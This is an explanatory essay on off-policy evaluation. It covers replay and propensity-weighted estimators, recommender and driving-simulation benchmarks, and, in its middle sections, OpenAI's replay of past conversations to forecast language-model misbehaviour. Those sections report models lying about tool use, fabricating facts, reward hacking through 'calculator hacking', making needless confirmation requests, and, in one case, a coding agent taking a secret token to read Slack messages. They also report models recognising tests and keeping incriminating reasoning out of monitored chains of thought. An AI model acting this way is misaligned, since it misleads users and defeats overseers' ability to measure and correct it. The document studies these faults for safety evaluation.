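A website can avoid much of this trouble by choosing some of its actions at random and recording the probability of each. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) tested the simplest method, replay, on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*.

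The log must come from a period when the site picked articles at random. Each entry has three parts: what the site knew about the visitor, which article it showed, and whether the visitor clicked. The method goes through the log one entry at a time:

1. Give the new rule the information about the visitor and let it choose an article.
2. If it chooses the article that the site actually showed, keep the entry and count the click or the lack of one.
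3. If it chooses a different article, discard the entry, because nobody knows whether the visitor would have clicked.
4. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of entries kept.

Because the site chose at random, whether an entry survives does not depend on the visitor. Li and colleagues prove that, if visits are independent and the audience stays the same, the surviving entries have the same distribution as those the new rule would have collected live.

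Replay discards a lot of data because, with K articles to choose from, it keeps only one entry in K on average. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at any moment and logged about 40 million events in ten days of November 2009, so a replay would keep roughly 2 million. That is plenty for estimating a click rate, but a clinic with 2,000 patients and 20 treatments would be left with only about 100 records.

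The lost entries cause a different problem if the new rule learns as it goes. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that such a rule learns only from the entries that replay keeps. If a news story is live for a day, the rule has only a twentieth of that day's visitors from which to learn who likes it, as if the news changed 20 times faster than it does. Extending the log by another month doesn't help, because next month's visitors see different stories. Replay therefore favours simple rules that learn quickly over better ones that learn slowly, and Nicol and colleagues think this probably explains why a very simple rule won a public contest on Yahoo's data. They propose resampling the log until it is K times as long, adding a little noise so that the rule doesn't memorise repeated entries.

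### Weighting each outcome by its probability

Replay in its basic form needs every action to have been equally likely. Inverse propensity weighting drops that requirement. A propensity is the probability that the old rule would take a given action in a given case. Write x for what was known about a case, a for the action taken, r for the result, p(a|x) for the old rule's probability of taking that action and π(a|x) for the new rule's. With n cases in the log, the estimated average result under the new rule is

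V = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × r,

where Σ means adding up over all the cases.

Suppose a site chose at random between option A, with probability 0.8, and option B, with probability 0.2. It showed A to 800 users, who clicked 80 times, and B to 200 users, who clicked 30 times. For the rule "always B", π is 1 when the site showed B and 0 when it showed A. Each click on B therefore counts as 1/0.2, or 5 clicks, and the estimate is (30/0.2)/1000 = 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.10 for "always A".

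Here the weights only reproduce the click rate among the 200 users who saw B. They matter when some users were more likely than others to see B. Suppose half of 1,000 users are sports fans, who saw B with probability 0.3, and the rest saw it with probability 0.1. If 150 fans saw B and clicked 30 times, and 50 others saw it and clicked twice, the raw click rate on B is 32/200, or 0.16. This is too high because fans were more likely both to see B and to click on it. The weighted estimate is (30/0.3 + 2/0.1)/1000 = 0.12, which is the correct average for an audience that is half fans.

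If the site had never shown B, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, state the condition generally: in each kind of case, the old rule must have had a nonzero chance of taking any action that the new rule might take. Statisticians call this overlap. We can't learn anything from a log about a drug that no doctor prescribed, or about releasing a type of defendant whom every judge jailed.

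Small probabilities are almost as bad as zero because they make the estimate very imprecise. In the first example, the estimate of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.027, compared with 0.011 if all 1,000 users had seen B. If the site had shown B to only 1% of users, each click would count as 100, and the standard error would be about 0.12, nearly as large as the estimate.

### The doubly robust estimator

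Another approach, the direct method, uses the log to fit a model that predicts the result q(x, a) of any action a in any case x. For each case in the log, it computes q(x, π), the average prediction over the actions that the new rule π would take, and then averages these values. Its estimates vary less than weighted ones, but they are only as accurate as the model. The method also gives estimates for actions that nobody ever took, and these are extrapolations.

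Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches, using an idea that statisticians had already developed for surveys and other incomplete data:

V = (1/n) × Σ { q(x, π) + [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × (r − q(x, a)) }.

The first term is the model's prediction. The second corrects that prediction using the logged results, weighting each of the model's errors. The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right.

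Suppose the true click rate for B in the site's log is 0.15, but a poor model predicts 0.12 for everyone. The model then predicts 24 clicks from the 200 users who saw B, but they clicked 30 times. Dividing the 6 extra clicks by 0.2, the probability of showing B, and averaging over all 1,000 users gives a correction of (6/0.2)/1000 = 0.03, which raises the estimate to 0.15. The table adds the case in which the recorded probability for B is wrong.

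| Recorded probability of B | Model's prediction for B | Direct method | Propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (right) | 0.12 (wrong) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (wrong) | 0.15 (right) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (wrong) | 0.12 (wrong) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.144 |

When both the model and the recorded probabilities are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is also wrong, but by less. Dudík and colleagues prove that its bias is the average of the two errors multiplied together. In the last row, the model is off by −0.03 and the true probability is a fifth lower than the recorded one, so the bias is −0.03 × 0.2, or −0.006. They also tested the three estimators on nine public datasets, where they knew every outcome and hid all but one per case. The direct method had by far the largest bias. Propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and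 the doubly robust estimates varied less.

A site can avoid the mistake in the table's second row if the software that picks the option also logs the probability of picking it. The propensities are then exact. In a hospital or a court, someone has to estimate them from the records.

### Long sequences of decisions

All of these formulas treat each case as one decision with one result. Dudík and colleagues assume that an action doesn't affect which cases come next. They contrast this with medicine, where a treatment usually has a lasting effect on the patient's condition and therefore on every later choice.

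When decisions build on each other, a logged case is direct evidence about a new rule only if that rule would have made the same decision at every step. Suppose a hospital logs 20 decisions per patient, each with two equally likely actions. A fixed new rule matches a given patient's whole sequence with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 1.05 million. With a million such patients, the hospital should expect about one match and has a nearly 40% chance of finding none. Any patient who matched would get a weight of more than a million, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on that patient's outcome.

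A rule that acted on every update of the Epic Deterioration Index would make twenty decisions in only five hours. More recorded sequences match the new rule if it stays close to the old one. If the two rules have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, about 12% of twenty-decision sequences match in full. Off-policy evaluation is therefore much better at assessing small changes to current practice than radically different ways of working.

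### Causes that the log leaves out

Propensity weighting corrects for differences between cases only if the log records them. If an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, which statisticians call hidden confounding, the estimate can be badly wrong.

An invented example shows that a nurse's unrecorded impression can even reverse a ranking of decision rules. In it, 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 look ill to the nurse and 800 look well. Of those who look ill, 50% would deteriorate without a doctor's visit and 40% with one. Of those who look well, 10% would deteriorate without a visit and 5% with one. The nurse calls a doctor for 160 of the patients who look ill and 80 of those who look well.

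| Rule | True deterioration rate | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Always call a doctor | 12% | 28% |
| Never call a doctor | 18% | 12% |

Calling a doctor helps every patient, but the records make it look harmful because the nurse called mostly for patients who were already doing badly. The doubly robust estimator gives the same wrong answer, since its model and its propensities are both estimated from records that leave out how the patients looked.

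*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the partial remedies researchers usually use when outcomes are missing from records of human decisions: estimating them from cases with known outcomes, substituting a related outcome, or using an instrumental variable such as which judge was assigned to a case. Each requires an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

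Without such an assumption, an evaluator may have to settle for a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial identification when decision makers see more than the file contains, meaning that the data narrow the answer down but don't fix it. The range can be wide, as the New York figures show. Judges jailed 26.4% of defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants were released and missed court. If the city had released everyone, the share who missed court could have been anything from 11.3%, if none of the jailed defendants had done so, to 37.7%, if all of them had. To get a single figure, the paper has to assume overlap and that the recorded information accounts for any link between a case's outcome and the chance that the outcome was recorded.

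Experienced decision makers may break the overlap assumption. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that people predicting an outcome will often agree on the clearest cases, so some kinds of case have almost no chance of getting a label. It proposes treating consistent human decisions as evidence about the missing outcomes. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but if they all share a mistake, the method would copy it.

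The website in the earlier examples chose items at random, so its click log has no hidden confounding. But the log can't show how users' tastes would have changed under a new rule. Each entry records one visitor's reaction to one item, and the visitor's interests at that moment depended partly on what the old rule had been showing. After six months of mostly celebrity news under a new rule, a user might like it more, tire of it, or leave the site. To estimate such effects from the log, the site would need users who happened to see what the new rule would have shown them on visit after visit. If the site chose one of 20 articles at random on each visit, only one user in 3.2 million would match a fixed rule over five visits.

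### How well offline rankings match live results

Li and colleagues at Yahoo compared their replays with live results. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw random articles while another saw the article with the highest estimated click rate. On each day, the click rate estimated by replay on the random group's records was very close to the live rate in the other group. To make the two rates comparable, the researchers had to count a visitor's repeated views of one article as a single visit, presumably because people are less likely to click on an article they have already seen several times.

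They then compared rules that learn. This was harder because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page and the log didn't record it. The offline and live figures therefore differed by a factor that changed from day to day. The offline ranking would still be reliable if that factor was the same for every rule. It was nearly the same for two simple rules over 16 days in 2009, when plotting one rule's factor against the other's gave a line with a slope of 1.02. When they compared a simple rule with a more personalised one over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.11. The offline test is therefore accurate enough to pick a clear winner, but it might misorder two rules that are within about 10% of each other.

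Yahoo's test had nearly ideal conditions, with random choices, millions of visits and results within seconds. Most recommendation research has no log of random choices and instead scores systems on held-out clicks or ratings. This reintroduces the problem of selective labels, because users can rarely click on items they weren't shown.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, checked such scores at the German online shop OTTO. For two weeks in 2024, they split users at random into five groups, with about 26.5 million product impressions in total. Each group got a version of one model with a different balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. The offline score was recall at 20, the share of clicks for which the clicked product was among the model's top 20 suggestions. A version with 1% higher recall had a click rate about 0.9% higher,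 so the score predicted clicks well, but the share of clicks that led to an order was about 0.2% lower. A team that wanted more orders per click would therefore have picked the wrong version if it had chosen by recall. The shop still sold more units, because the extra clicks outweighed this loss. Since all five versions came from one model, the test is weaker evidence about how well recall would rank different kinds of models.

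*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares rankings of 97 configurations of different kinds of model. The researchers ranked them on several versions of an ordinary held-out test, using film ratings from the site MovieLens, and again on much fuller judgments from 51 users, who had said how interested they were in each of a large pool of films. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the aim was to find films of great interest for a list of ten, the best test design reached only 0.29. This means roughly that the two rankings put just under two-thirds of all pairs of models in the same order, when guessing would get half. With lists of 100, the best figure was 0.43. The top two models on the fuller judgments ranked no higher than 22nd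 and 23rd on any version of the ordinary test. No single test design was best throughout. The fuller judgments aren't live results, and Parajuli and colleagues note that even a perfect offline test might miss feedback loops and long-term satisfaction.

A live test can also pick the wrong winner if it is too small. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, ran 10,000 trials in an artificial environment where they knew which of two recommendation rules was better. When the rules were fairly similar, comparing their average results in an A/B test picked the worse one 27% of the time. Propensity weighting on a log from one of the rules picked the worse one 9% of the time, although its estimate for each rule was less precise.

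This happens because both weighted estimates come from the same users. If the log happens to contain unusually keen users, both estimates are too high, but the difference between them barely changes. An A/B test uses separate groups, so one group can happen to have keener users than the other. This is an advantage of offline comparison, and it fits the earlier observation that rankings often hold up better than scores. But the advantage applies only to random noise. In the artificial environment, the propensities were known and users didn't change in response to the rules.

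In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about such rankings. They used doubly robust estimates from simulated A/B tests to compare rules that adapt to each user with rules that treat everyone alike. The estimates correctly showed that adapting helps when users differ in how they respond and adds little when they don't. The researchers then ran the same rules in a simulator with the same response probabilities that generated the log, which they describe as a best case. Even so, they recommend off-policy evaluation for screening candidates and don't treat it as a guarantee of the exact order in live use. One reason is that the offline estimate applies to a fixed rule, while a deployed rule keeps learning from users.

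## Replaying past conversations with a new language model

Before a company releases a new language model, it wants to know how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use, for example by inventing facts or helping someone plan a crime. The company can have the new model reply to users' messages from logged conversations with the previous model, then grade the replies. A grader can spot many faults in the reply itself, without knowing what the user did next. The company can't keep only the log entries where the old and new choices match, as Yahoo did, because two language models almost never write the same reply.

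*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new language model, a method called deployment simulation. It follows work on "production evaluations" that three of the researchers published in December 2025, and it tracks slightly refined versions of the misaligned behaviours listed in that earlier work.

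Most safety tests use prompts that people wrote by hand, that a model generated, or that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are much harder than ordinary ones, so the tests can't show how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. The tests can also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and models often recognise them as tests. They are still the better way to check behaviour in dangerous but unusual situations.

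### The five steps

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a "prefix", and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
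4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, freeze the instructions that a grading model will use for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Despite its name, the method is a replay and not a closed-loop simulation, because the user's side of the conversation stays as recorded.

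Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't cover them.

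A GPT-5 model graded both the replayed and the real conversations. This makes the two rates comparable, but if the grader always missed some kind of fault, neither rate would include it and the forecast would still look accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so the test gave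 no direction. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation got 8 right and the challenging prompts 9, not much better than guessing.

The forecast rates were usually fairly close too. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault's real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to reach when some faults are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, graders found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in fewer than 5. Anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted which of the two would be more common.

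Williams and colleagues therefore set a harder test in advance: their forecasts for GPT-5.4 had to beat the simple guess that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The forecasts failed this test. They were better than the guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that a method no better than the guess would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

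| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

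The simulation's forecast was closer than the guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows which rates have changed a lot until after release. Before release, a developer can only see which changes are forecast to be large. The forecasts implied that six rates would roughly double or halve, or change by even more. Four of these moved in the forecast direction, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common when they had been forecast to become much rarer.

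The comparison with challenging prompts was more favorable to deployment simulation. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had made deployment simulation look better than it was. One was in the rates they had estimated from the challenging prompts, and the other was in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

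| Stage | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from April, before outcomes were seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues warn that the last figure shouldn't count as confirmation, because they already knew the outcomes when they made the corrections. Both corrections weakened their own case, so there is little reason to suspect their motives. Still, a p-value just under 0.05 from nine categories is weak evidence.

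### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

Calculator hacking is a fault in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training in ways its developers didn't intend. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI wasn't tracking it. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the fault, so the same audit would have revealed it before the real release. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit has been tested on only one new fault, which was fairly common.

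The forecast of the fault's rate in GPT-5.4 was the worst of the 20. The simulation predicted 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A team that relied on the forecast would have thought the fault had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when its rate had actually tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for a fault's rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

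r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The first bracket is the error from prefix shift, because its two rates differ only in their prefixes. The second bracket is the error from environment fidelity. Its two rates come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the artificial conditions of the replay, such as browser tools that don't work quite as they do in ChatGPT. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

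The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. That would be good news, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts predate the correction, so we can't tell from them how much it helps.

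Sampling only the most recent conversations might reduce prefix shift. The rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

The environment is much harder to reproduce when the model is an agent that edits files, runs commands and contacts other services. One coding task can involve hundreds of steps, and each depends on the state of a computer that has since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a data leak.

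Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could see what had happened in the original task and run commands in a copy of the code from that time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and read from network services, but not change them.

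To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The second result is good evidence that the simulations looked realistic to that judge. It is less direct evidence about misbehaviour rates, but those also looked similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks.

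OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Both models used the same kind of simulated tools, so some of the simulation's errors should cancel in the comparison, as random noise did when two recommendation rules shared one log. The simulation was somewhat less convincing than before, with a realism win rate of 42.6%.

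### Whether the model recognises the test

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to appear less dangerous, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill. Good behaviour in the test would then be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Adding more test cases wouldn't help if the model recognised those as tests too.

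Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for a broader habit called metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI define metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task as presented, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

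| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

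The format of the ordinary tests, such as exam-style questions, made them easy to spot. In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replayed chats therefore seem to contain few obvious clues. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

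Results from coding agents are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated tools may have revealed the test, or newer models may mention tests more often in real use as well. The original traffic came from several models, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and replayed coding work, which suggests the simulation was realistic. It also regards the 42.6% win rate as the more informative figure. However, that figure measures how often a judge could identify the real task afterwards, not whether Astra suspected a test while working.

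OpenAI also repeated the comparison after excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in one test of an earlier model, o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of training and release, but they couldn't yet tell whether o3 had stopped metagaming or only stopped putting it into words.

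### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people who got free access to the models and agreed to publication. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

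Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. In the main paper's analysis of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original conversations took place long before that fault existed.

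Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, and some faults are hard to identify without it. An invented fact, for example, is easier to recognise as a fabrication if the reasoning shows that the model had no source for it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

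WildChat worked much less well for faults involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the rest. That figure must come from a different calculation than the averages above, which are too close together to allow so large a gap, but a second measure of error was also significantly worse for these categories. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

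### A user who never reacts

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. If it samples the user's tenth message in a conversation with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 writes a new answer to that message, but the first nine exchanges are still with GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies too and been warmer, the user might have confided more and asked for something different by the tenth message. The replay doesn't test GPT-5.4 in that conversation. It also ends before the user can object to the new reply, act on it or ask for more.

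Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit but report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. They give no figures for these experiments and don't describe the simulated users. An improvement might also have been hard to see while the replay environment was causing much larger errors. OpenAI writes in its summary that simulating several turns may become important for realism later.

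Their analysis of errors provides better evidence. The prefixes from GPT-5.4's real conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies, while those from GPT-5.2's do not. Switching between the two sets changed no forecast by more than a factor of about 2.5, so users' reactions probably had only a moderate effect on these 20 rates. But this was a single upgrade between similar models, and the real conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, which may be too soon for users to have changed how they use a model.

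The rate per reply can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. A slight tendency to flatter, like that of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, may look harmless in any single reply. The forecast rate for encouraging emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. One would expect this kind of fault to grow over a conversation, which could explain the gap, but so could errors in the environment. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in conversations with simulated users, since some problems may emerge only in long exchanges.

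### Rare failures and new abilities

A replay can find a fault only if one of the sampled prefixes triggers it. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, which is far too many if they are catastrophic.

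The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations has a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers take this as evidence that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare faults by sampling more of the prefixes that are likely to trigger them, then correcting for the resulting bias, much as inverse propensity weighting does. But if a new model has abilities that the old one lacked, users will ask it for things they never asked the old one, and no weighting can recover requests that aren't in the log. The researchers say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method works after such a jump in abilities.

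Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay past conversations with GPT-5.4, and cautioned that the results reflected one point in time and that usage changes. Replaying last week's conversations instead of last year's leaves less time for usage to change. This helps much less if the new model gains the ability to spend the user's money, because last week's conversations contain no requests to do that.

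## Simulated environments and simulated users

When developers replay a log, the recorded events don't change in response to the new system. A simulator adds a model of how the world would respond, such as how other drivers would brake, how many people would click on an advertisement, or what a customer would type after a wrong answer. Developers can then test actions that nobody took in the past and follow their simulated consequences. But the results are only as good as the model, and developers usually have to build it from the same records, which don't show what those untried actions would have led to.

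### Open-loop and closed-loop tests in driving

The planner in a self-driving car chooses the car's path over the next few seconds. In an open-loop test, developers show the planner a recorded moment from a human's drive and measure how far its proposed path is from the one the driver took. They then move on to the next recorded moment, whatever the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, and the planner makes its next decision from wherever the car ends up.

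Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write the closed loop as two updates that their simulator repeats ten times a second:

own car's next state = C(π(m, x)),

other vehicles' next states = F(m, x).

Here m is the map, x is the recent movement of every vehicle, π is the planner, C is the controller that turns the planner's output into steering and speed, and F is the traffic model. The results of both updates become part of x at the next step, whereas in an open-loop test x always comes from the log.

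This difference determines whether small errors can build up. Suppose a planner drifts 5 cm to the left of the human's path every second. The open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path before each decision, so the drift looks negligible. In a closed-loop test, if the planner didn't correct the drift, the car would be 1.5 metres off the path after 30 seconds and might be partly in the next lane. A planner trained on recordings of good driving may have had no examples of that position and may fail to recover.

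A model can also score well on open-loop tests by continuing its car's recent motion, because most cars keep doing what they were just doing. Researchers showed this in 2023 on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with its own simulator. Their model ignored all other vehicles and extended its own car's motion along the centre of the lane, yet it did very well on the open-loop test. A good planner, however, can lose points for overtaking a cyclist slightly earlier than the human driver did. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that, on nuPlan, learned planners did best in open-loop tests but a simple rule-based planner did best in closed-loop ones.

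Some newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results for eight driving methods on two benchmarks. Distance from the human's path had no clear relationship with closed-loop driving scores (a rank correlation of −0.36, with a p-value of 0.43). A score that also accounts for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90, although it put some methods in the wrong order. Progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83. Collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly every method scored close to the maximum. With so few methods, these figures are rough, and the true value behind the 0.90 could plausibly be as low as 0.5.

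#### Traffic that reacts

A closed-loop test can also mislead if the simulated traffic behaves unrealistically. The nuPlan simulator controls other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead and their relative speed. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these cars can't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, which can hide a planner's faults and bias the rankings. The planner that won nuPlan's early closed-loop comparison used the same formula as the traffic around it, and *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that this may have given it an unfair advantage.

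Peng and colleagues replaced the formula with a traffic model trained on recorded driving. To save computing time, the model controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the rest follow their recorded paths. The table shows closed-loop scores for three planners and the recorded human path under both kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Random scenarios, formula traffic | Random scenarios, learned traffic | Hard scenarios, formula traffic | Hard scenarios, learned traffic |
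|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planner wins with either kind of traffic in random scenarios, but only with formula traffic in hard ones. The learned traffic is probably more realistic, since its gaps and closing speeds were closer to those in the recordings. The human path also scores much better in it, as expected if the simulated cars behave more like the cars the human met. However, the traffic model and the two learned planners all learned to imitate human driving, so the unfair advantage may have shifted from the rule-based planners to the learned ones.

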